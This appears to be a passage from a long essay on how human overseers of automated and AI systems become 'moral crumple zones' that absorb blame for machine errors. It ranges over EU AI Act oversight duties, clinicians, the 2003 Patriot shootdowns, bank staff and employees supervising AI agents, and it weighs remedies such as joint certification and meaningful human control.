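The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the rewrite would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing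 Article 22 still applies.

### What the AI Act requires of each party

The EU AI Act has more detailed rules on oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. It divides the duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The table summarises *Article 14*, on design, and *Article 26*, on use.

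| Party | Main duties concerning oversight |
|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. Build in oversight measures, or identify measures for the deployer to adopt. Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions for use. Assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Monitor the system, report risks and suspend its use if necessary. Keep the logs it controls for at least six months. |
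| Overseer | None in either article |

Providers and deployers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower ceilings for smaller firms. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", meaning organisations such as providers and deployers, not the individuals operating the system. Neither article determines who must compensate someone harmed by a wrong decision; that depends on product liability and national law.

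VDE, a German engineering association, quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority". In a workplace, that is usually the employer rather than the employee who oversees the system. But a self-employed recruiter who uses a high-risk hiring system would be both deployer and overseer, and would personally bear the deployer's liability.

For everyone else, the Act seems to assign responsibility correctly, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining an overseer or a newspaper from naming one. An employer's compliance can even strengthen the case against the overseer. The employer can produce a training certificate to show that the overseer knew the system's limits, and a job description to show that the overseer could have overridden it. These documents appear to satisfy the knowledge and control conditions for blame, whether or not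 the overseer had a realistic chance to notice the mistake.

The Act's treatment of automation bias carries a similar risk. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also find that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers, and that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce.

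Awareness is a weak remedy because people often trust machines even when warned not to, as The Straits Times column points out. A warning may do less to prevent that trust than to establish that the overseer should have known better. Tesla used its warnings in much the same way after the Key Largo crash.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. If each wrongly confirmed a quarter of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one false match in 16. But the same blurred photograph could mislead both of them, and each might check less carefully because the other is also checking. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the second check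 disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest.

### When these duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet because the EU postponed both in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original dates as August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027.

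The delay will last much longer for some systems. If a system is already on the market or in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore install hiring software in November 2027 and never have to comply with Article 26 when using it, as long as the design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

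AI in machinery will follow a separate route. By August 2028, new health and safety requirements must reflect the AI Act's design rules, including Article 14, but they need not reflect Article 26. A factory operator may therefore get a machine with a suitable override but not the AI Act's guarantee that the employer will provide the training and support to use it.

The amendments did not change the deployer's duty to assign competent and trained overseers, which remains in the current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. But they weakened a more general duty in Article 4, which used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Some guides, including VDE's, use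 Article 4 to interpret overseers' "competence", so an employer might now argue that the standard is lower.

### The critique of mandatory oversight

Meg Leta Jones made an early version of the critique in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015). Bainbridge had shown that designers who focused on the machine could make the operator's job harder. Jones argued that lawmakers repeat this mistake when they focus on what the automation does and neglect how people and machines depend on each other. As a result, laws meant to protect human values can protect them less.

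In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence is against this.

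He also argues that these policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem legitimate. An agency that could not otherwise defend an unreliable system may be able to do so by promising that an official will check every result. The agency and its supplier can then avoid accountability for the harm the system causes. Kroll and colleagues similarly object to AI safety practices that push control down to operators and users, calling this "laundering responsibility".

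Experiments on automation bias support Green's first argument, but they do not show that people are useless as overseers. With incentives and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about two in five faulty answers. Oversight at that level would be a valuable addition to a reliable system but a poor main safeguard for one that often made serious mistakes. Green objects to laws that use human oversight as the main safeguard for such systems.

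He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. The benefits office would have to test whether its reviewers catch wrongful rejections before relying on them.

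Green's proposal would put the main decision in the hands of people with the time and records to make it well. But an agency could treat the justification as a formality, just as it can a human reviewer. Public review reduces this risk only if somebody outside the agency has the expertise to challenge the evidence. The proposal covers only governments, and most lenders and employers have no equivalent of democratic approval.

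Rebecca Crootof, the discussant for Elish's 2016 talk, wrote *Humans in the Loop* (2023) with Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The paper distinguishes nine roles that a human in the loop might play, such as correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of those affected, or slowing the process down. Another is to bear liability or censure.

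These roles need different resources. Correcting errors takes time and information. Protecting someone's dignity may require a meeting, even if the decision stays the same. Slowing the process down conflicts with any daily case quota. Bearing liability requires little more than a named person. If a law requires a human without specifying the role, an employer can choose the cheapest one.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is better than many laws that require human oversight because it gives the oversight a purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. An overseer who is there only to take the blame does not serve that purpose.

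Crootof and her co-authors also warn against adding a human simply to make up for a machine's weaknesses. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The Straits Times traces such lists to the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. A combined system may have the weaknesses of both, rather than the strengths these lists lead people to expect, if the machine cannot recognise an unusual case and the person has stopped looking for one.

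### Four hundred files a day

Suppose the reviewer at the benefits office has to approve 400 files in an eight-hour day. With no breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each file. If it takes 20 seconds to open a file and record the result, 52 seconds remain for reading it. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can complete 48 files in a day, and the office needs nine reviewers instead of one.

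The office reports that its reviewer overrides the software in 1% of cases, or four files a day. This shows that the reviewer can override the software, but not whether the reviewer chose the right files or how many errors got through.

| Software's errors in 400 files | The four overrides | Errors corrected | Errors approved | Correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All justified | 4 | 0 | 0 |
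| 20 | All justified | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 20 | Files picked at random | 0.2 on average | 19.8 on average | 3.8 on average |

A reviewer who catches every error and one who picks files at random can have the same override rate. A higher rate is not necessarily better, since Douer and Meyer's students overruled an accurate light too often. If managers set a minimum rate, reviewers short of time can meet it by overriding a few files that look doubtful.

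The office would learn much more by checking the files that the reviewer approved. A second person could spend ten minutes on each file in a random sample, without seeing what the software had decided. In the middle row of the table, 16 of the 396 approved files are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain about four of these on average, and would have only about a 1% chance of containing none. Checking the sample would take one person about two working days.

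Suppose the woman who was in hospital complains, and an investigator spends ten minutes on her file, finds a letter from the hospital on the ninth page, and concludes that any competent reviewer would have seen it. That may be true of a reviewer with ten minutes, but this one had 72 seconds. The manager who set the quota made it likely that the reviewer would miss the letter, but the manager's name is not on the decision. If the system logs how long each file was open, a disciplinary panel may see that the reviewer spent only 50 seconds on this one, while the reviewer's lawyer can point out that every other file received about the same.

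It is not clear that this arrangement would breach the AI Act, since neither article mentions time. A regulator could argue that time is part of the "necessary support" for an overseer, or that nobody can effectively oversee a system at this speed. The office could reply that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

The provider could settle the matter by specifying a minimum review time in the instructions, which the deployer would have to follow. But a provider that markets its software as labour-saving has a commercial reason not to specify one.

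### The case for keeping a person

The evidence against human oversight mostly concerns people who check a stream of results that are nearly all correct. Hearing appeals is different because the person affected brings new information, and people who received a wrong decision are more likely to appeal.

Suppose the office stops asking its reviewer to approve all 400 files and has the same person hear appeals instead. The software still makes 20 errors a day. Thirty people appeal, and 12 of them are victims of those errors. The reviewer now has 16 minutes for each case, and 40% of the cases contain an error, compared with 5% before. Even if the reviewer corrected only half of the 12, that would be six corrections, compared with four when approving every file.

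Appeals can correct an error only if someone appeals, and in this example eight errors never reach the reviewer. The woman in hospital may not open her post until the deadline has passed, and nobody appeals against a payment that the office made by mistake. An appeal can also come too late if a decision, such as an arrest, does immediate harm. But appeals are a good reason to keep the right to human intervention in Article 22, even if routine approval achieves little.

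People can also deal with cases that the designers did not foresee. Once the office knows about the hospital case, its supplier can add a rule for hospital stays. But a person with enough time and the authority to make an exception can respond to the first case of its kind, whereas the software will treat it like any other until someone changes the rules.

Another reason to require a person is that officials have to answer to the public. A claimant is entitled to expect somebody to explain a refusal, and a legislature can question an official but not a program. Without a responsible person, an organisation may blame the computer, an excuse that Nissenbaum described. The organisation is still legally liable, but a claimant who cannot find anybody to discuss the decision with may never bring a legal claim.

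This is a good argument for having a responsible person, but not for making that person the reviewer. A reviewer who knows only that the software recommended rejection cannot explain the reasons for it. The head of the office can explain why the office bought the software, what error rate it accepted and why it gave reviewers 72 seconds per file. A law concerned with public accountability should therefore name a senior official as well as require human review.

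The Straits Times column ends by warning that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. This is plausible when the illusion leads an organisation to neglect other safeguards, but removing the reviewer helps only if the organisation then improves those safeguards. If an office removed its reviewer and changed nothing else, it would make a few more errors, though the reviewer would no longer be there to take the blame for them.

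### Oversight or a signature

Employers can easily mistake the appearance of oversight for actual oversight. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people regard human oversight as "a panacea". Longo describes how an operator's duty to oversee a system can be reduced to confirming a prompt on a dashboard. He recommends assessing such requirements by whether they support human judgement or merely demonstrate control on paper.

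A practical test of human review is how easily the reviewer can override the machine. If approval takes one click but an override requires a written explanation and a supervisor's consent, the employer has made agreement easier, and reviewers will notice, especially if they have hundreds of other files to finish. An employer that wants independent judgement can require the same brief explanation for approvals and overrides, or ask for reasons only in a random sample of cases.

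The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the machine. A reviewer who sees only a score and a recommendation can check whether the two are consistent, but not whether either is right. The office could show the reviewer the claimant's documents before the software's recommendation. This takes longer, but it makes the reviewer form an independent opinion first.

A reviewer who finds the same mistake in five claims needs the authority to stop the software from deciding similar ones until someone has investigated. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a way to halt a system in a safe state, and Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend a system in some circumstances. Reviewers are unlikely to use these powers if they expect to be punished for the resulting backlog.

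The Commission must issue guidelines on applying both articles, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has already produced one on Article 14. The Commission's guidelines could require deployers to record how many cases each overseer handles, how long a proper review takes, and how often independent checks find errors in approved cases. An investigator would then have evidence about the deployer's choices as well as the overseer's.

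## Clinicians, soldiers and office workers who approve machine output

Elish based her concept on people at the controls of machines. Other researchers have since applied it to people who approve machine recommendations, such as a doctor who accepts a drug dose, an officer who authorises a strike or a clerk who releases a payment.

These operators often have advantages that a safety driver lacks. They may have minutes or days to decide, and they may have their own information, as when a doctor examines the patient. Many belong to professions that train them to reject bad advice and expect them to do so.

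It is easier to blame someone for approving a machine's decision than for a lapse of attention, partly because an approval leaves a record. A doctor's name is already on the prescription, but investigators needed video and streaming records to establish what the safety driver Rafaela Vasquez was doing before the Tempe crash. A professional who signs also seems to have adopted the machine's decision, while a safety driver has only failed to prevent one.

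### The liability sink in medicine

In medicine, a liability sponge is usually called a "liability sink". Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may unfairly absorb legal liability for errors over which they had limited control. They are concerned about the standard arrangement, in which software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or rejects it.

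The clinician is usually the easiest person to sue, because the patient knows who treated them and the medical notes record what that person decided. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonable professional. A product liability claim against the developer requires proof of a defect, which may be hidden in software the patient has never seen.

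Suppose a man arrives at hospital with a blood clot in his lung. The hospital's software calculates a dose of blood thinner from an old record of his weight, which is 20 kilograms too low, so it recommends too little. If the doctor approves the dose and the clot grows, the man's lawyers will argue that any competent doctor would have weighed him.

If the doctor instead overrides the software and gives the right dose for the patient's real weight, the patient may still suffer a serious bleed, which is a known risk of the drug. The patient's lawyers can then produce a log showing that the software recommended a smaller dose and the doctor ignored it.

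The doctor who overrode the software gave the correct dose and should win, provided that somebody recorded the man's real weight. The doctor who followed the software has a weaker defence, although it improves if the screen did not show which weight the software had used. A clinician can be sued for either choice, though not necessarily held liable, and even a weak claim can take years to defend.

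Medical papers describe legal rules that would leave much of the liability with clinicians. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025), the developer is liable when an autonomous tool is used correctly. If the tool only assists, the clinician is liable even for the software's errors, because the clinician could have assessed the patient independently. The review says the question of liability has no definitive answer yet.

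A rule like this would give developers a reason to describe their products as assistive. Two products could give the same advice, and clinicians could follow both equally often, yet the developer would be liable for only one.

*Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem* (2026), a paper on monitoring hospital infections, says that clinicians may be liable if they follow highly personalised AI advice that departs from standard treatment and the patient is harmed. This encourages them to use AI only to confirm what they already think. This is legally safer for them, but the software then never changes a treatment, so patients who need an unusual one do not benefit from it.

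Both papers summarise the law for medical readers, but a court's ruling would depend on local law and the facts of the patient's case. Employers are often liable for their staff's negligence, so a hospital may pay the damages, as airlines did in the early autopilot cases. The clinician may still face a professional regulator or lose patients' trust.

### What clinicians expect to happen

Many clinicians expect to take the blame. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagined a colleague who trusted the machine and whose patient then died by suicide. The psychiatrist thought the colleague would still be at fault, because a doctor is supposed to oversee the system.

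*Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (2025) reports similar worries among British general practitioners. One asked who would take the blame, and another feared that a patient would sue them for "not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

The clinicians in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022) worried that patients' families or others could sue them for acting too slowly on a warning, or not at all. One imagined being off sick for a few days when the software flagged a patient. This comes very close to a moral crumple zone, because the software would create a record that the clinic knew of the danger, even though the responsible clinician could not have read the warning.

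Another clinician thought sharing access with a care team would reduce each person's liability. It might, but it could also make the patient less safe if everyone assumed a colleague had responded.

Only three of the 20 participants in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025) raised the legal implications of not following the software's recommendation. Two thought that AI tools could help protect them by documenting the reasons for a decision. A log that records an override can also record the doctor's reasons for it, if the software provides a place to enter them.

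These are all predictions by people with a stake in the answer. They are good evidence that clinicians fear liability, a fear that could lead to unnecessary tests, but they are not evidence that anyone has taken the blame for a machine's mistake.

### Soldiers without awareness or agency

Military operators may have to approve a machine's output with much less time and poorer information than a doctor has. According to Devitt (2022), people can be morally blamed for a decision only if they know the situation in which they are deciding, are able to intervene, and have agency over the decision.

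The first two conditions resemble the usual requirements of knowledge and control. The third covers operators who understand the situation and have a working override but are under heavy pressure to comply. As with tracing, Devitt makes an exception for people who caused their own ignorance.

Devitt builds on the political scientist Neta Crawford's work on civilian deaths in war. Crawford found that militaries typically attribute disproportionate harm to a few "bad apples" who kill deliberately, or to "mad apples" who have lost the ability to make decisions. This explanation overlooks deaths that result from rules of engagement, procedures and training. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose own military has put them in an untenable position.

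An operator may be unable to judge a system's output even when the software usually works. Devitt mentions a medical AI model that learned to predict severe Covid-19 partly from whether patients had been lying down for their scans. Researchers can find such a flaw by examining the model, but an operator in battle has little chance of discovering that a targeting system relies on a similar shortcut. Devitt argues that people who cannot critically examine a system's output are not informed enough to be responsible for it.

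Such operators may also suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in, or failed to prevent, something that violates their moral beliefs. This can happen even if no one else blames them. An operator cleared by an inquiry could still feel responsible for a death, so correcting the public account of an accident would not remove all of the harm.

Others may instead become detached from the decisions they approve. Devitt wants militaries to ask operators how responsible they feel for particular decisions, and to assess these psychological risks as they would other workplace hazards. Her claim that society is likely to punish operators is a prediction, and her proposals would help test how operators themselves respond.

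### The Patriot incidents of 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. On April 2, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry summary says the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

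Much of what the crew needed to know was missing or wrong. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad.

The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile. By Devitt's conditions, the crew could intervene but had poor awareness of the situation, and their training had weakened their agency.

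The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on the Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so a system that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would produce as many false targets as real ones. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

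Neither review put the blame mainly on the crews. The British inquiry listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the Tornado's identification equipment among the contributing factors. Both reviews looked for causes and lessons rather than deciding whom to punish. The incidents are therefore a well-documented case of operators with limited control, but the official findings did not make them moral crumple zones.

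### Schwarz on responsibility in war

Reviews of this kind assess whether the equipment, training and rules were adequate. The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks the debate about military AI has become too focused on such matters. She objects in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026) that work on "responsible AI" is largely about compliance with the law of war, although a lawful action is not necessarily ethical.

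She traces the word "responsibility" to Latin terms for pledging something in return. On her account, being responsible means answering to other people, which requires treating everyone affected by the use of force as a human being rather than a datapoint. She wants militaries to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future.

If she is right, an operator's approval alone cannot make an automated strike responsible. Someone who sees only a classification and a countdown may never consider the people the strike would harm. Her question about a more violent future also applies to those who order and buy weapons, whom an inquiry into one strike might ignore.

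Her approach gives less help in deciding how much blame an operator deserves. The Patriot crew could hardly have thought of the Tornado's pilot as a human being when the computer had indicated that there was no pilot. She also risks understating the value of legal rules, because a soldier who wants to refuse an order is in a stronger position if the order is clearly unlawful.

### Office workers who explain the machine's decision

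Some workers have to answer for a machine's decisions but have no power to approve or reject them. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 workers in the United States for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software allocated work or recommended management decisions. The researchers found that the software played three roles.

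| Software's role | Where they found it | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Healthcare | The clinician | Check the advice and make the final decision |
| Arbiter | Finance | The software | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Scheduling, hiring and similar work | The software, by default | Follow the output or justify departing from it |

Lee and colleagues call the finance workers "explainers-of-record". One banker said of customers the software had refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer who had dealt with two friends in very similar situations could not explain why one got a loan and the other did not. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the software had not fully accounted for these circumstances,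 but it gave them few ways to add the information.

The researchers use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the software. This resembles a moral crumple zone, but it can arise every day without an accident.

Workers who were allowed to reject the software's advice did not always feel free to do so. A recruiting director said that once the software had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". He would presumably have to defend himself again if the candidate he chose instead turned out badly.

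The study is small, and each role occurred mainly in one kind of work, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the software's role from that of the industry. They did not interview the people who designed the systems or chose to deploy them. The paper reports no case of an employer disciplining a worker, or a customer suing one, over the software's decision. Explaining a refusal to an angry customer is unpleasant, but the customer may still blame the bank.

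SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) mentions a larger field study with similar findings in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. In Harvard Business Review, Anne-Sophie Mayer and two colleagues reported that employers expected workers to justify and defend AI-generated decisions they had not made.

### Employees who supervise AI agents

The systems in those interviews mostly produced a single recommendation or decision. AI agents, by contrast, are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, sometimes delegating parts to other agents. The person supervising them may see very little of the process.

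Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to pay a company's overdue invoices. The agent has a second agent look up the suppliers' bank details, and the second agent copies one supplier's account number from a fraudulent email. The first agent then prepares a list of payments. The employee sees familiar suppliers and correct amounts and approves the list, which sends that supplier's payment to a thief.

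*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it may not be feasible or reasonable to expect a user to audit agents far down a chain of delegation. The agent in charge may not be able to audit them either. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a coordinating agent has limited insight into the reasoning of the agents below it, while those agents lack the wider context. The paper warns that human operators at the edge of such a system can become moral crumple zones.

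Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent completes each of 20 steps correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, about 18% of its finished tasks will contain at least one error. An employee who checks only the final result may miss many of these errors.

People still exposed the company to the theft by letting an agent take bank details from emails and not requiring a phone call to the supplier before a payment to a new account. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that calling an agent "autonomous" hides choices like these. They point out that when an agent deletes a company's live software, one person has defined its permissions and another has authorised its use.

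SmarterArticles describes a related idea from a paper in the journal Digital Society, a "responsibility cascade" in which moral responsibility diminishes with each step of an agent's workflow. Such a cascade could lead to a moral crumple zone, though the two seem like opposites. Everyone involved in the invoice system might feel only slightly responsible for it until the money disappears and an investigator finds one employee's name on the approval. The paper is conceptual, so the cascade is a prediction about such workflows rather than a documented case.

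The evidence about contracts is firmer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service for AI tools and found that they hold users responsible for an agent's output, no matter how much the agent did by itself. The suppliers have therefore assigned responsibility before anything goes wrong, as the software companies Nissenbaum criticised did in their licences. But when the user is a company, the terms do not determine which of its employees should answer for a mistake.

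### Naming an owner

Companies are being advised to name a person accountable for their AI agents. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether responsible governance would fail if it treated agents as autonomous decision makers. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 respondents agreed. The article about the panel recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, but also governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it.

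SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, since a company can easily name someone but has to work much harder to govern a system. Naming someone is useful if that person can change how the agent works. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, says that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". She would hold an employee who reviews one exception responsible only for the decision they can actually make.

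In the invoice example, the process owner would be whoever decided what the agents could do with bank details. The employee who approved the list would be responsible for checking what it showed, such as whether the company owed those amounts.

TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* (2026) reports that non-technical decision makers often want to place liability on technical staff. Akira Bell, the chief information officer of the research company Mathematica, said that people sometimes want her both to make things easy and to own the risk. She told them that the two could not coexist. Her account describes managers trying to assign responsibility in advance, and she was senior enough to object.

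### Can a professional refuse to sign?

An employer could reply that this is fair, because professionals are paid to exercise judgement. A doctor who does not understand a recommendation, or an accountant who cannot verify a payment, can refuse to sign. On this view, someone who signs anyway has chosen to vouch for the result and cannot later complain that they had no control.

This reply works well for some of the clinicians Lee and colleagues interviewed. A radiologist told them that "the human is still the gold standard" and that doctors make the final call. He can look at the scan himself, and his profession treats disagreeing with the software as a normal part of the job. If he approved an obviously wrong reading without looking, he would deserve much of the blame.

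It does not work for the bankers, who had no decision they could refuse. It is also weak when the professional has only the machine's output to go on, like the employee who approved the payments. That employee could have refused to approve any list without seeing the source of every account number, but anyone who did this every day would soon be doing the agents' work by hand.

According to Porter and colleagues, the duties of a role should be achievable, clear, suited to the context and consistent with the person's other duties. An employer who tells an accountant to verify every payment and also to clear the whole queue by noon has assigned conflicting duties. Missing the deadline would be the responsible choice, but the accountant might be marked down for it at the next performance review.

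The argument from pay is mistaken because financial liability is different from moral blame. An insurer takes money to cover losses it did not cause, and an employee could in principle accept a higher salary for bearing a financial risk. But being paid to sign does not make anyone morally to blame for an undetectable mistake. Pay can justify expecting more care and skill from a professional, if they would have made a difference.

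The freedom to refuse also depends on what happens to people who use it. If a doctor declines to approve a recommendation and a manager passes it to a colleague who will, the refusal has left the doctor worse off without changing the patient's care. An employer who blames staff on the grounds that they were free to refuse should be able to point to employees who refused to sign, had their concerns investigated and suffered no penalty.

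## Ways of matching responsibility to control

An operator's responsibility can exceed their control because they have too little control or because other people expect too much of them. Some remedies therefore give operators more control, and others reduce their responsibility. Both shift part of the cost to someone else, usually a manufacturer, employer or insurer.

### Certifying the human and the machine together

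When regulators certify an autopilot only as equipment, the pilot can look like the only part of the system that failed. Elish asks how certification could reflect what researchers know about people working with machines, but leaves the answer to future research. One answer would be to test the crew and the automation together. Ordinary crews would fly a simulator, the testers would make the automation fail without warning, and the regulator would approve the aircraft only if enough crews regained control.

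Aviation has moved some way towards matching responsibility to control. Since 2013, an American rule for large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1302, has required manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely do their work with the cockpit equipment. The design must also, as far as practicable, help crews manage the mistakes they are likely to make. Elish's claim that no certification covers the interaction between pilot and automation is therefore too strong for airliners approved under this rule, but the A330 entered service almost two decades before the rule existed.

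The manufacturer pays for joint tests and for any redesign. It also cannot easily blame a pilot for failing at something that a third of the crews in its own test could not do. But a successful test could count against the pilot. If 19 crews in 20 recovered, a lawyer could argue that a crew that crashed was unusually bad, even though the regulator had accepted in advance that one crew in 20 would fail.

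Tests can also miss rare failures. If all 60 crews in a test recover, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Crews in a test expect something to go wrong, and testers may simulate one fault without the other alerts it would cause, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Elish also asks how anyone could certify an "unbounded" system, such as one based on deep learning.

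### More staff, closer monitoring and longer warnings

Employers can give operators more control without waiting for a regulator. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second employee back in each test car and installed cameras that alert an inattentive driver. The company had to pay two people for each car. Uber's experience doesn't show how much the second person helped, because the company also changed the monitoring and the automatic braking.

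Drivers can learn to meet a monitoring system's requirements without becoming much more attentive. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they spent more time on other activities. Tesla's system checked mainly for a hand on the wheel. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to get around, although a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

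Monitoring also produces evidence against the operator. Uber recorded its operators but rarely looked at the recordings until something went wrong. An employer that does this can prove an operator's fault without having done much to prevent it.

Longer warnings help with the handoff problem, but people differ greatly in how long they need. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers take back control in a simulator in non-urgent conditions. Some needed about two seconds and others more than 25. A warning period based on the average driver would be too short for many people. A longer period works only if the car can keep driving safely until it ends, so the manufacturer has to build a more capable car.

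### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

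Suppose a car park has a motorised gate that closes ten seconds after a car passes, unless something blocks a light beam at bumper height. An attendant in a booth has an emergency stop button. The owner wants the gate to keep out strangers' cars and, above all, not to hurt anybody. But the gate would close on a child small enough to stand below the beam. It fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the fact that matters most, which is that a person is in the way.

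The gate may also fail the tracing condition, because nobody both understands the danger and recognises that they may have to answer for it. The attendant has never heard of the blind spot. The installer knows about it but thinks safety is the owner's responsibility, and the owner assumes the installer has dealt with it.

The attendant's button satisfies neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. The owner could meet the tracking condition by fitting a sensitive edge that reverses the gate on contact. A manager could meet the tracing condition by studying the test results, deciding whether the remaining risks are acceptable and taking responsibility for that decision. The gate could then be under meaningful human control with nobody in the booth.

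Responsibility then falls on the manager and the owner, who can change the gate. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) make it a design requirement that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

The case for this approach is mostly philosophical. No trial has shown that systems designed this way have fewer accidents or lead to fairer blame. The conditions also don't settle disputes about values. If the owner wants the gate to close quickly and the neighbours want it to close slowly, somebody still has to decide whose reasons count.

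A company could also imitate tracing by giving a manager a form to sign. Under Longo's more demanding standard, people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does when they design, use and review it. A manager who cannot delay the gate's opening day over a bad test result does not meet that standard.

### Immunity for the British user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* reduces the operator's responsibility. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control an authorised self-driving car but is not doing so because its self-driving feature is on. That person does not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The immunity changes when the car issues a transition demand, a request that the user take over within a set period.

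| Situation | Does the user answer for how the car drives? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | No |
| The car has issued a transition demand and the period is still running | No |
| The period has ended and the user has not taken over | Yes, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the situation |
| The user took over in time | Yes, except for an offence that results from what the car did earlier, if the user then drove carefully and competently |

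The immunity covers only the way the car drives. A user can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed, leaving the car illegally parked, failing to pay a toll, or tampering with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it is not authorised to.

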